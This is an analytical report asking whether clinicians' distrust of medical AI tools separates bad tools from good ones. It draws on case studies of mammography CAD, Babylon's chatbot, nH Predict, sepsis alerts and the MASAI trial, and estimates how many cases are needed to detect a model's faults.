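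Any harm CAD still did may have come from making radiologists miss cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, which comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD on the harder images. But such an effect is plausible, because Alberdi and colleagues had seen readers treat the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman, contrary to their instructions. Their experiments, like later ones on automation bias, suggest that this leads readers to get some diagnoses wrong. In 2001 Vyborny had encouraged that sort of confidence by saying that when the computer made no mark, the chance of cancer was one in 10,000. That figure is so low in large part because only about one in 200 women screened has cancer.

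The radiologists who complained were right that the marks were mostly useless, and the 2007 and 2011 studies confirmed that false alarms were more common when radiologists used the marks. Few of those who complained seem to have worried that an unmarked cancer would become easier to miss.

Their distrust may also have contributed to the poor results. In the British trial that Alberdi and colleagues analysed, 50 readers without CAD made 741 wrong decisions about cancers, and the software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those cases. If the readers had acted on every correct mark, and the software had never misled them, CAD would have raised their sensitivity by about 10 percentage points, but it produced no significant change. In a University of Chicago study, radiologists dismissed 70% of the correct marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing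 breast CAD*. The software was still at fault, because users learn to ignore a tool when only one in hundreds of its marks is right about a cancer. By Vyborny's figures, three mammograms in four had at least one mark, so a radiologist who trusted every mark would have recalled most healthy women.

Researchers did more than the radiologists who used the tool to turn doubts about it into a test. After Gur's results appeared in 2004, *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, the editorial that had questioned the payments, called for continued investigation of screening technologies after approval. Elmore and Carney, who wrote it, then both worked on the 2007 study. Neither was a radiologist, and there is no account of radiologists' complaints prompting them.

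The findings did not stop the spread of CAD. By 2012, radiologists were using it on 83% of screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied, at a national cost of more than $400 million a year. In a commentary on that study, adapted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD. On 1 January 2017, new billing codes covering the mammogram and CAD together replaced the separate codes for CAD, according to EmblemHealth's 2016 notice to doctors. AuntMinnie noted that under the proposed version of the change, payments to clinics would not fall despite the loss of the separate fee.

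### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon was a London company that offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised them how urgently to seek help. In June 2018, at an event at the Royal College of Physicians, the company announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for British general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, rejected the comparison.

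By then a consultant oncologist, David Watkins, had been posting the chatbot's failures on Twitter for more than a year under the name Dr Murphy. He would invent a patient with a textbook emergency, enter the symptoms and publish a recording of the answers. In one of his best-known cases, from 2019, he described a 60-year-old woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested a panic attack or depression. When he entered the same details for a man, it suggested a possible heart attack.

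Watkins gave up his anonymity in February 2020, at a debate at the Royal Society of Medicine. Babylon responded by calling him a troll in a statement. The company said he had run about 2,400 tests and complained about fewer than 100 of the results, and that its own doctors had found genuine errors in 20, which it had corrected. Watkins disputed the figure of 2,400.

Babylon presented 20 errors in 2,400 tests as a good record, but the figure means little as an error rate. The company's doctors reviewed only the cases Watkins had published, so any errors in the other tests would not have been counted. His tests also didn't represent Babylon's patients, because he was looking for dangerous answers, and a persistent tester will find some in any symptom checker. Babylon did, however, accept 20 of his findings. For a fault such as missing a heart attack, one confirmed case is enough to require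 a correction, whatever the overall rate.

Independent evidence on that rate is sparse. In a 2018 *Lancet* comment, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong reviewed Babylon's own comparison of its software with doctors, but did not run a new test. They objected that the comparison used a small number of invented cases and that doctors had typed in the answers, when real patients might have described their symptoms differently. They found no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and said it might do significantly worse. In 2020, researchers at Ada Health, a competitor, tried eight symptom checkers on 200 invented cases. Babylon's advice on urgency was safe in about 95% of the cases where it gave any, close to the 97% that the general practitioners in the study achieved. Ada had no reason to flatter Babylon, so the result is evidence that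 the chatbot was not generally dangerous, though it can't rule out failures on particular emergencies.

In December 2020 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which oversees medical devices in Britain, wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them. The letter became public the following March. Babylon had registered the chatbot in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products, and the agency acknowledged that the rules for such software needed strengthening. The agency did not publish a test of the chatbot or find that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

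Babylon ran out of money in 2023 after heavy losses. Its American business went into bankruptcy, and eMed bought much of its British business. The company's collapse does not show whether the chatbot worked well, just as the sale of Watson Health did not show whether Watson did.

### nH Predict

An insurer that covers nursing home or rehabilitation care must decide when to stop paying. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, sold software called nH Predict that estimates how many days of this care a patient will need. It bases the estimate on past patients with similar diagnoses, ages, living arrangements and physical abilities. NaviHealth promoted the software as a way to plan recovery and avoid unnecessary days in institutions.

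In articles that began in March 2023, doctors and nursing home staff told STAT that insurers were ending payment for patients who could not yet manage at home, on about the date the software predicted. That November, former naviHealth employees told STAT that managers had expected them to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, and that they risked discipline if they strayed from the target. Their complaint resembles that of Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who drew blood because she thought an alert obliged her to. A forecast that is right on average will still be wrong for many patients, and a 1% margin leaves staff almost no room to correct it.

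UnitedHealth denies using the software in this way. It says that nH Predict guides families and care providers but does not make coverage decisions, and that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined how UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers handled care after a hospital stay for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Its majority staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with the company's efforts to automate its reviews. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised Medicare Advantage and the company's clinical practices.

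The insurer's own records show the doubling, but they are weak evidence that nH Predict caused it. The figures cover requests for approval before care began, whereas the software mainly forecast how long care would last. The subcommittee did not compare those forecasts with how long patients turned out to need care.

Families of patients, including the estate of Gene Lokken, sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment while knowing that it had a 90% error rate, a figure they base on the share of denials reversed on appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that the company relied on this.

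If both allegations are true and the company issued 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 of them and won 18. The other 9,980 went unexamined, so based on the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unexamined ones were correct, to 99.98%, if none were. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But the sickest patients, and those without relatives to help, may be the least able to appeal, so some of the worst denials could be among those nobody contested.

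An error rate for denials, even a correct one, measures the insurer's decisions rather than the model's forecasts. On appeal, reviewers decide whether the insurer should have paid under the coverage rules, often using medical records that the first reviewer had not seen. They can reverse a denial because of missing paperwork even if the forecast was accurate, or uphold one under the rules even if the patient needed twice the predicted days. Appeals also leave out patients for whom the model predicted too long a stay, since nobody appeals against too much care. Reversals are common even without this software. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole overturned more than 80% of the refusals of prior approval that patients or doctors appealed in 2022 and 2023.

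Measuring the model's error would require a random sample of its forecasts and doctors who judged how long each patient needed care without seeing the forecast. Comparing forecasts with actual stays could understate the error, because the forecasts can affect how long patients stay. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 because the software predicted 17 days, many patients will leave that day, and the prediction will look correct even if they needed more care.

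In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both rest on the argument that UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff or physicians would make decisions. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true when deciding whether they could support a claim. As of that ruling, no court had found that nH Predict was inaccurate or that UnitedHealth had let it replace clinical judgment. The two surviving claims depend on who made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without anyone measuring the model's accuracy.

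### The three cases compared

| | CAD | Babylon's symptom checker | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the doubts on record before the test? | Yes, from 2001 | Yes, from 2017 | Yes, from 2023, but no test has followed |
| Did an independent test find a weakness? | Yes. Large studies found no clear benefit, and two found more false alarms | Not a clear one. Babylon admitted 20 errors, and a rival's test found its urgency advice nearly as safe as doctors' | No published test of its accuracy |
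| Was it the weakness clinicians had doubted? | Partly. They complained of false marks, and rarely of cancers the software left unmarked | Yes, for the 20 errors | Unknown. Staff objected mainly to how managers used the forecasts |
| Did the doubts cause the test? | Researchers' doubts probably did, with no sign that radiologists' complaints did | Watkins ran his own tests, and they led to the company's review | They were followed by a Senate report and a lawsuit, neither of which tested the model |
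| Was the distrust justified? | Yes, as to false marks | For particular errors, by the maker's admission | Not established |

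## Does clinicians' distrust separate bad tools from good ones?

Radiologists were right that most CAD marks were useless, and oncologists abroad were right that Watson for Oncology often gave advice that didn't suit their hospitals. Neither case shows how seriously a hospital should take complaints about the next tool it buys. That depends on how many faulty tools clinicians accept and, even more, on how often they distrust tools that work.

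### How much a complaint is worth

Suppose hospitals use 100 tools, 30 of them bad, and clinicians distrust 80% of the bad ones. The table shows two possibilities for how many of the 70 good ones they also distrust.

| | Clinicians distrust 60% of good tools | Clinicians distrust 20% of good tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tools they distrust | 24 | 24 |
| Good tools they distrust | 42 | 14 |
| Chance that a distrusted tool is bad | 24 in 66 (36%) | 24 in 38 (63%) |
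| Chance that a trusted tool is bad | 6 in 34 (18%) | 6 in 62 (10%) |

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that a tool is bad, and its clinicians distrust 80% of bad tools. If they also distrust 60% of good tools, their distrust of this one raises the chance that it is bad only to 36%, which would hardly change anyone's plans. If they distrust 20% of good tools, the chance rises to 63%, and the hospital should test the tool soon.

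The columns differ only in how many good tools clinicians distrust, so a study of failed tools alone could not show which was true.

How often distrust is correct also depends on the share of tools that are bad. If 10 in 100 were bad, even the more discerning clinicians would be right about only 31% of the tools they distrusted.

All these rates are assumptions, and no published study appears to have measured them. A study would need a full list of the tools a group of hospitals uses, a record of what clinicians thought of each one before anyone tested it, and an independent test of every tool, including those nobody had complained about. It would also have to account for disagreement among clinicians, such as the split among American radiologists over CAD. Until then, only individual cases are available.

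### A fault that doctors' decisions barely corrected

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw information from each patient's records and considered whether to enroll them.

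The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if it had treated equally sick patients equally.

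The bias arose because the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It didn't use race as an input, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination may all contribute to the difference. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so anyone who checked them against actual costs would have found little wrong.

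Doctors could correct the bias when they chose whom to enroll. The researchers measured how much they did so by comparing actual enrollment with three simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| Method of choosing patients | Share of those chosen who were Black |
|---|---|
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted number of active chronic illnesses among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
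| Highest predicted number of active chronic illnesses, ignoring the program's score | 29.2% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share of Black patients by 8.6 percentage points over random choice. The doctors raised it by 0.9 points, about a tenth as much, and by the researchers' own test even that increase could easily have been chance. Obermeyer and colleagues write that doctors "redress a small part" of the bias, which is a generous reading of this result.

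The doctors weren't entirely free to choose, because enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended. The researchers measured the doctors' decisions but didn't ask their opinions, so some may have suspected that the program passed over their sickest patients. If so, this had little effect on who got help, and the researchers don't mention any complaint as the reason for their study.

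The researchers approached the maker only after finishing the analysis. The maker repeated it on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. When the researchers and the maker changed the program to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The fault was large, but fairly easy to fix once someone had found it. Nobody knows how many similar faults remain in other tools, because a fault that clinicians accept is found only if someone with the right data looks for it.

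### Useful alerts that dispatchers did not follow

The best evidence on a useful tool that staff seem to have ignored comes from a randomized trial in Copenhagen, where the dispatchers who answer emergency calls are nurses and paramedics. If they recognise that a patient's heart has stopped, they can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) while the ambulance is coming. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyses the audio of each call and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen.

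The software processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of which concerned confirmed cardiac arrests. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. It also raised many more false alarms. Of its alerts, 17.8% were for real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls the dispatchers took to be arrests.

In the trial, when the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 confirmed arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5% of the 336 when they could not, a difference that could have been due to chance. In both groups, they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the alert appeared after about 1.4 minutes. If they had accepted every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more arrests.

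Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and write that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its alerts. Nobody asked the dispatchers what they thought of the software, so the trial is only indirect evidence of distrust.

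The trial was also ill-suited to detecting a benefit. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups, but dispatchers working without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, which left room for a gain of at most 9.5 points. The true effect could have been anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 points. Dispatchers could also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls without them, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

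The dispatchers had good reason to reject most of the alerts they rejected. Across both groups, the software raised 4,283 false alarms. Dispatchers sent the full response for a cardiac arrest anyway in 2,764 of those calls, and something less in the other 1,519. Following every alert would have meant 1,519 unnecessary full responses to recognise 54 more arrests, and in 32 of those arrests the dispatcher never saw the alert. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest, so a dispatcher who had listened to the caller and did not suspect an arrest would have been right to doubt the alert about 28 times in 29.

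The service might still have done better to follow the alerts. The 1,519 extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, which may be justified by 54 more chances to start CPR early. Because missing a cardiac arrest does so much more harm than sending an unnecessary ambulance, dispatchers could misjudge whether the software was worth following even if they were right about nearly every alert they dismissed. The trial did not test whether following the alerts would have saved lives.

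### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

Staff at Johns Hopkins responded to most alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed by the university's researchers. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed 469,419 patient encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The system flagged 6.7% of them, including 82% of those with sepsis. Doctors and other senior clinicians could respond to an alert by entering in the record whether the patient had sepsis. They did so for 89% of the patients flagged, and for 73% within three hours. Studies of other systems usually report responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

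*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts this with the Epic Sepsis Model, reporting that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The contrast is consistent with clinicians responding more to better models, but the hospitals also differed in workflow and in the support they gave staff. The commentary warns against attributing the contrast to a single cause.

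*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) gives a better comparison, because the 20 doctors and nurses interviewed, at one of the Johns Hopkins hospitals, had used two sepsis alerts. The older alert fired when a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. All the clinicians preferred the newer one, TREWS. They had found the old alert unreliable, and one doctor complained that it kept asking for another lactate test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

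These clinicians preferred one alert to another, which a general dislike of alerts would not explain. Records of the old alerts were missing, so nobody could check whether TREWS was more accurate at that hospital. Similar rules elsewhere had been right about fewer than 20% of the patients they flagged, while TREWS, by the researchers' definition of sepsis, was right about 25% across the five hospitals. The interviews are limited evidence because they covered people who already used the system, and the research team included its developers.

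The clinicians also trusted TREWS for reasons other than its accuracy. Some used it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, and they valued being able to question its designers. Few could explain why it was more reliable than the old alert, and some wrongly thought it worked the same way, by checking whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. The developers had also responded to feedback by making it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. That made the alerts easier for clinicians to verify, but it must have delayed some of them. A hospital that judged sepsis models by how much staff trusted them might therefore favour the model that gave less warning.

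The two-year data show that the response to an alert depended partly on who received it. When patients had sepsis, clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert within three hours. Clinicians who had recently dealt with another alert were also more likely to do so. Clinicians were less likely to respond after a day with many alerts, and more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night. The patient's condition had little to do with whether they responded. Henry and colleagues suggest that some people are more willing to trust new tools, but also mention experience with the system and workload as possible reasons.

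When clinicians did evaluate an alert, they could partly tell good ones from bad. They confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' definition. The published totals imply that they confirmed about 25% of the rest. The gap may overstate their skill, because the researchers applied the definition to records that partly reflected the clinicians' own decisions.

### Whether prompt confirmation helped patients

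Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it. *When the algorithm passes the test* reports that a study of TREWS at several hospitals found fewer deaths. The university's claim of nearly 20% fewer deaths is presumably based on that study.

Neither result came from random assignment. A doctor who confirms an alert thinks the patient has sepsis and will probably order antibiotics, so some of the 1.85 hours would have appeared even if the alert had told the doctor nothing new. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms. The comparison is therefore partly between obvious and obscure cases, and doctors tend to treat obscure cases later with or without software. The researchers adjusted for differences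 in the patients' records but could not adjust for what a doctor saw at the bedside and did not write down.

A fairer comparison would randomly assign patients or wards to have alerts or not, but few studies do this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three, including one of TREWS, measured effects on care or outcomes. One of the three was a randomized trial of a different alert in Thailand. When staff had the alert, 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. This supports the idea that a sepsis alert can speed up treatment, but it is not evidence about TREWS.

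Even if TREWS worked at Johns Hopkins, it might not work elsewhere. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to use the TREWScore, an earlier score from the same line of work, in intensive care in the Netherlands. The attempt ran into differences in the patients, the available measurements and the definition of the outcome. TREWS is a promising tool that its users came to trust, but it is not proven.

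### Mammography software after CAD

Clinicians can also keep distrusting a type of tool after better versions appear. Large studies showed that older CAD programs brought no clear benefit, but newer software has done much better in the Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as CAD had done.

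The main question was how many women would be diagnosed with breast cancer between screening rounds, after a normal result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
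| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the first row as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be chance. The true effect could have been anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that they would accept the AI as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did so.

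The gain in sensitivity is harder to dismiss as chance. The AI group had 82 cancers between screening rounds and the other group had 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Combined with the sensitivities, those counts imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between rounds. Some of the remaining cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. The second possibility is less worrying than it was with CAD, because MASAI's sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts.

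The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without raising the rate of false alarms. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening. A radiologist who learned from CAD to distrust all mammography software would now reject a useful tool, even though the original distrust was sound. The trial doesn't show how radiologists would perform with every such product, and it compared using AI with having two radiologists read each mammogram, whereas American clinics mostly use one reader.

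### What radiologists think of AI now

Recent surveys find that radiologists are interested in AI but have limited trust in it. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), 17 radiologists rated how confident they would be in using AI as a companion reader. Their average rating was 5.4 out of 10, and 13 of them thought AI could not replace human radiologists. The radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026) were keen to use AI, partly because of a shortage of radiologists, but said they would always put their own opinion first.

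*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (2026), a review of Italian research, describes larger surveys. In one 2021 survey, 77% of radiologists favoured AI and 5% opposed it. In a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, 36% used AI every day and 68% were optimistic about it. Among the users, 30% called it decisive and 27% ineffective.

Those last two figures might mean that some radiologists had good software and others had bad software, or that they had similar software and different temperaments. The published summary does not link the opinions to particular products, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Most surveys of this kind have the same problem. A question about AI in general measures something like a baseline attitude. To find out whether clinicians distrust worse tools more, researchers would have to ask about specific tools whose accuracy had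 been measured.

### Expert knowledge or general resistance

Clinicians' distrust suggests expert knowledge when they make specific complaints and distrust sounder tools less, but general resistance when opinions vary more from person to person than from tool to tool. The evidence from Johns Hopkins partly supports both explanations. Clinicians there preferred the newer alert and gave specific reasons, but their response to it also varied with the department, the shift and how recently they had used it.

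Expertise and resistance can operate at once, and resistance can make expertise look better than it is. Suppose clinicians distrust half of the same 100 tools on principle, including 15 of the 30 bad tools and 35 of the 70 good ones. They judge the rest on their merits, recognising 9 of the other 15 bad tools and wrongly rejecting none of the good ones. They now distrust 24 of the 30 bad tools, or 80%, but 15 of those 24 only because of blanket dislike. Because they also distrust 35 good tools, a tool they distrust has only a 41% chance of being bad. Without the blanket dislike, they would distrust fewer bad tools, but every tool they distrusted would be bad.

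Researchers who study adoption tend to treat distrust as an obstacle. *From resistance to reliance* (2026) suggests that the central question may be whether radiologists are willing to trust AI and use it appropriately, rather than whether AI outperforms them. Henry and colleagues likewise recommend working on clinicians' knowledge, experience and perceptions, as well as on the system's performance. That advice is sensible when the tool works. At Michigan, however, nearly nine in ten alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were wrong, so following the advice would have meant teaching nurses to respond faster to mostly false alerts.

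At least some clinicians who distrust alerts seem willing to change their minds given evidence. In the interviews, Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before the patient had obvious symptoms. Some wanted results from clinical trials. Others said they would need to see for themselves a case where someone dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

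## Which errors can a clinician see from the bedside?

If a doctor won't trust a sepsis alert until one they dismissed turns out to be right, they may wait a long time. The patient has to develop sepsis, the doctor has to hear about it, perhaps days later and from another ward, and someone has to remember the alert. Clinicians learn about a model mostly from cases like this, and some faults produce far more of them than others.

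### What each fault looks like on a ward

False alarms are the easiest errors to notice because a nurse has to stop work and check the patient, only to find nothing wrong. When the model misses a patient, no alert prompts anyone to check. If a doctor recognises sepsis on her own, she has no reason to look up whether the model flagged the patient. If she doesn't recognise it, nobody yet knows the patient has sepsis.

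Clinicians can only partly see the problem of late warnings. A doctor who gets an alert after ordering antibiotics knows that this alert was useless, but doesn't know whether colleagues get theirs in time. A nurse who hasn't heard about the order may count the late alert as a success.

A clinician cannot detect poor calibration from a single patient. Someone with a predicted risk of 20% either develops sepsis or doesn't, and both outcomes are consistent with the prediction. Epic's scores add to the difficulty because they look like percentages. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version, its PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so a doctor who took a score of 90 to mean that sepsis was almost certain would have been wrong at least half the time.

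Bias against a group is just as hard to see one patient at a time. The doctors who enrolled patients in the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could see that a particular Black patient was very ill. To see the bias, they would have had to compare Black patients with White patients who had the same score, which takes large numbers. Dutta and colleagues had 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals, but only 36 of the septic patients were recorded as multiracial or other. The model's AUROC for that group was 0.90, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.85 to 0.94. Wong and colleagues checked the same model by age, sex, race and ethnicity at four health systems. They found that its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but found no other major differences.

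### How many cases it takes to notice

Even a visible fault is hard to tell from bad luck at first. If a model has a PPV of 30%, a nurse's first five alerts will all be false about one time in six.

Suppose a nurse has been told to expect a PPV of 30%, but the true figure is 12%. An alert has an 88% chance of being false if the PPV is 12% and a 70% chance if it is 30%, so each false alert favours the lower figure by 0.88/0.70, or 1.26 to 1. Each true alert favours the higher figure by 0.30/0.12, or 2.5 to 1. If 4 of the first 33 alerts are true, multiplying the ratios together gives about 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Someone who initially gave the lower figure a 30% chance of being right would now give it about 90%.

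If *p* is the true rate and *q* the expected one, the average evidence per case, on a logarithmic scale, is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). Dividing ln 20 by that average gives the typical number of cases needed. The estimates below were calculated for this report and assume that the clinician remembers every case and learns how each one turned out.

| Fault | True rate | Expected rate | Cases needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
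|---|---|---|---|
| Far too many false alerts | PPV 12% | PPV 30% | 33 alerts |
| Somewhat too many false alerts | PPV 7% | PPV 13% | 160 alerts |
| Many missed patients | Sensitivity 33% | Sensitivity 60% | 20 patients with sepsis |
| A few more missed patients | Sensitivity 55% | Sensitivity 60% | 580 patients with sepsis |
| Risk overstated twofold | 10% develop the condition | 20% predicted | 82 patients given that prediction |

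The PPVs in the second row are the lowest that Wong and colleagues found for the first and second versions of Epic's model. The number of alerts needed depends slightly on the direction of the change, and staff used to a PPV of 7% would need about 133 to establish that a new model had a PPV of 13%.

Before covid, a nurse with five typical patients at one of the 24 hospitals in the alert count would have had an alert about every other shift. At three shifts a week, she would have taken five months to see 33 alerts. Ten such nurses who recorded their alerts in one place would have collected 33 in just over two weeks.

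Missed patients are rarer. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, about 7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, so a ward would need about 300 hospitalizations to see 20 septic patients. At six admissions a day, that would take 50 days. Someone would then have to check whether the model had flagged each of the 20 in time, which might take an afternoon. To detect a sensitivity of 55% where 60% was expected, the same ward would need about 8,800 hospitalizations, which would take four years. Michigan's whole hospital would need about ten weeks.

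A single ward can detect a large error in a model if someone keeps a record, but detecting a modest one requires data from a whole hospital or several.

Real clinicians will usually need more cases than this, and some will reach the wrong conclusion. The nurse needs an expected PPV for comparison, which a vendor's AUROC doesn't give her. She also has to know the patients' outcomes. At Penn, 11% of flagged patients met the sepsis criteria when the alert fired, compared with 30% within 48 hours. If a nurse had been promised a PPV of 30% but judged each alert by the patient's condition when it fired, she would need only about 30 alerts to collect apparent 20-to-1 evidence against the model, even though it was performing as promised.

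An emergency doctor who likes a sepsis model and an intensive care nurse who doesn't may both be right about their own patients, because the model can perform differently in each unit. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They think the model has more trouble ranking patients in intensive care because nearly all of them are at high risk.

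### Why one terrible recommendation can be enough

An oncologist can reasonably distrust a tool after a single case. Watson for Oncology recommended bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding, contrary to the warning on the drug's label. Suppose a sound tool would make a mistake like that once in 10,000 cases and an unsafe one once in 100. One such mistake is then 100-to-1 evidence that the tool is unsafe. By contrast, one missed sepsis patient is only 1.7-to-1 evidence that a model detects 33% of sepsis cases rather than 60%, because even the better model misses four patients in ten.

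The oncologist can also recognise the mistake before anyone acts on it, because she knows about the drug independently of the software. A doctor looking at a sepsis alert has no equivalent of the drug's label, and may have to wait hours or days to learn whether the alert was right.

However, doctors can learn little else about a tool from whether they have seen it make a terrible recommendation. If such recommendations occur once in 100 cases, about half of the doctors who have used the tool for 69 patients will not have seen one. A tool could also make no terrible recommendations and still recommend a slightly inferior drug to every patient. None of those recommendations would shock an oncologist on its own, and only a trial or a large follow-up study would show the harm.

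### When clinicians' decisions define the right answer

The assumption that outcomes are known is especially doubtful for sepsis, because researchers identify septic patients partly by what clinicians did. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient could not count as having sepsis, however ill he was, unless clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics.

In a hypothetical case, the model flags a patient with sepsis, but the doctor decides that the patient is dehydrated and orders neither cultures nor antibiotics. The patient dies, and the death certificate gives heart failure as the cause. A study using this definition would record a patient without sepsis and a false alert. If the researchers also scored overrides, they would count the doctor's as correct. If the model had not flagged the patient, they would have counted the absence of an alert as correct.

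A study that counts only the sepsis cases clinicians recognised can overstate or understate a model's sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, clinicians recognise 80 of them, and the model flags 48 of those 80. The study reports a sensitivity of 60%. If the model also flagged 4 of the 20 patients nobody recognised, its true sensitivity is 52%. If it flagged 16 of them, its true sensitivity is 64%, and the study has counted those 16 alerts as false alarms, although they were the most valuable because clinicians had missed those patients.

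The Michigan validation has the same limitation. One of its definitions of sepsis depended on cultures and antibiotics, and the other on a diagnosis code, so clinicians had recognised or recorded a likely infection in the patients it counted as missed by the model. The result is still damning, because the model failed to flag patients whom the staff identified. But the study could not count patients whom both the staff and the model missed. Human review is also least able to find these patients, because the clinician and the model agree.

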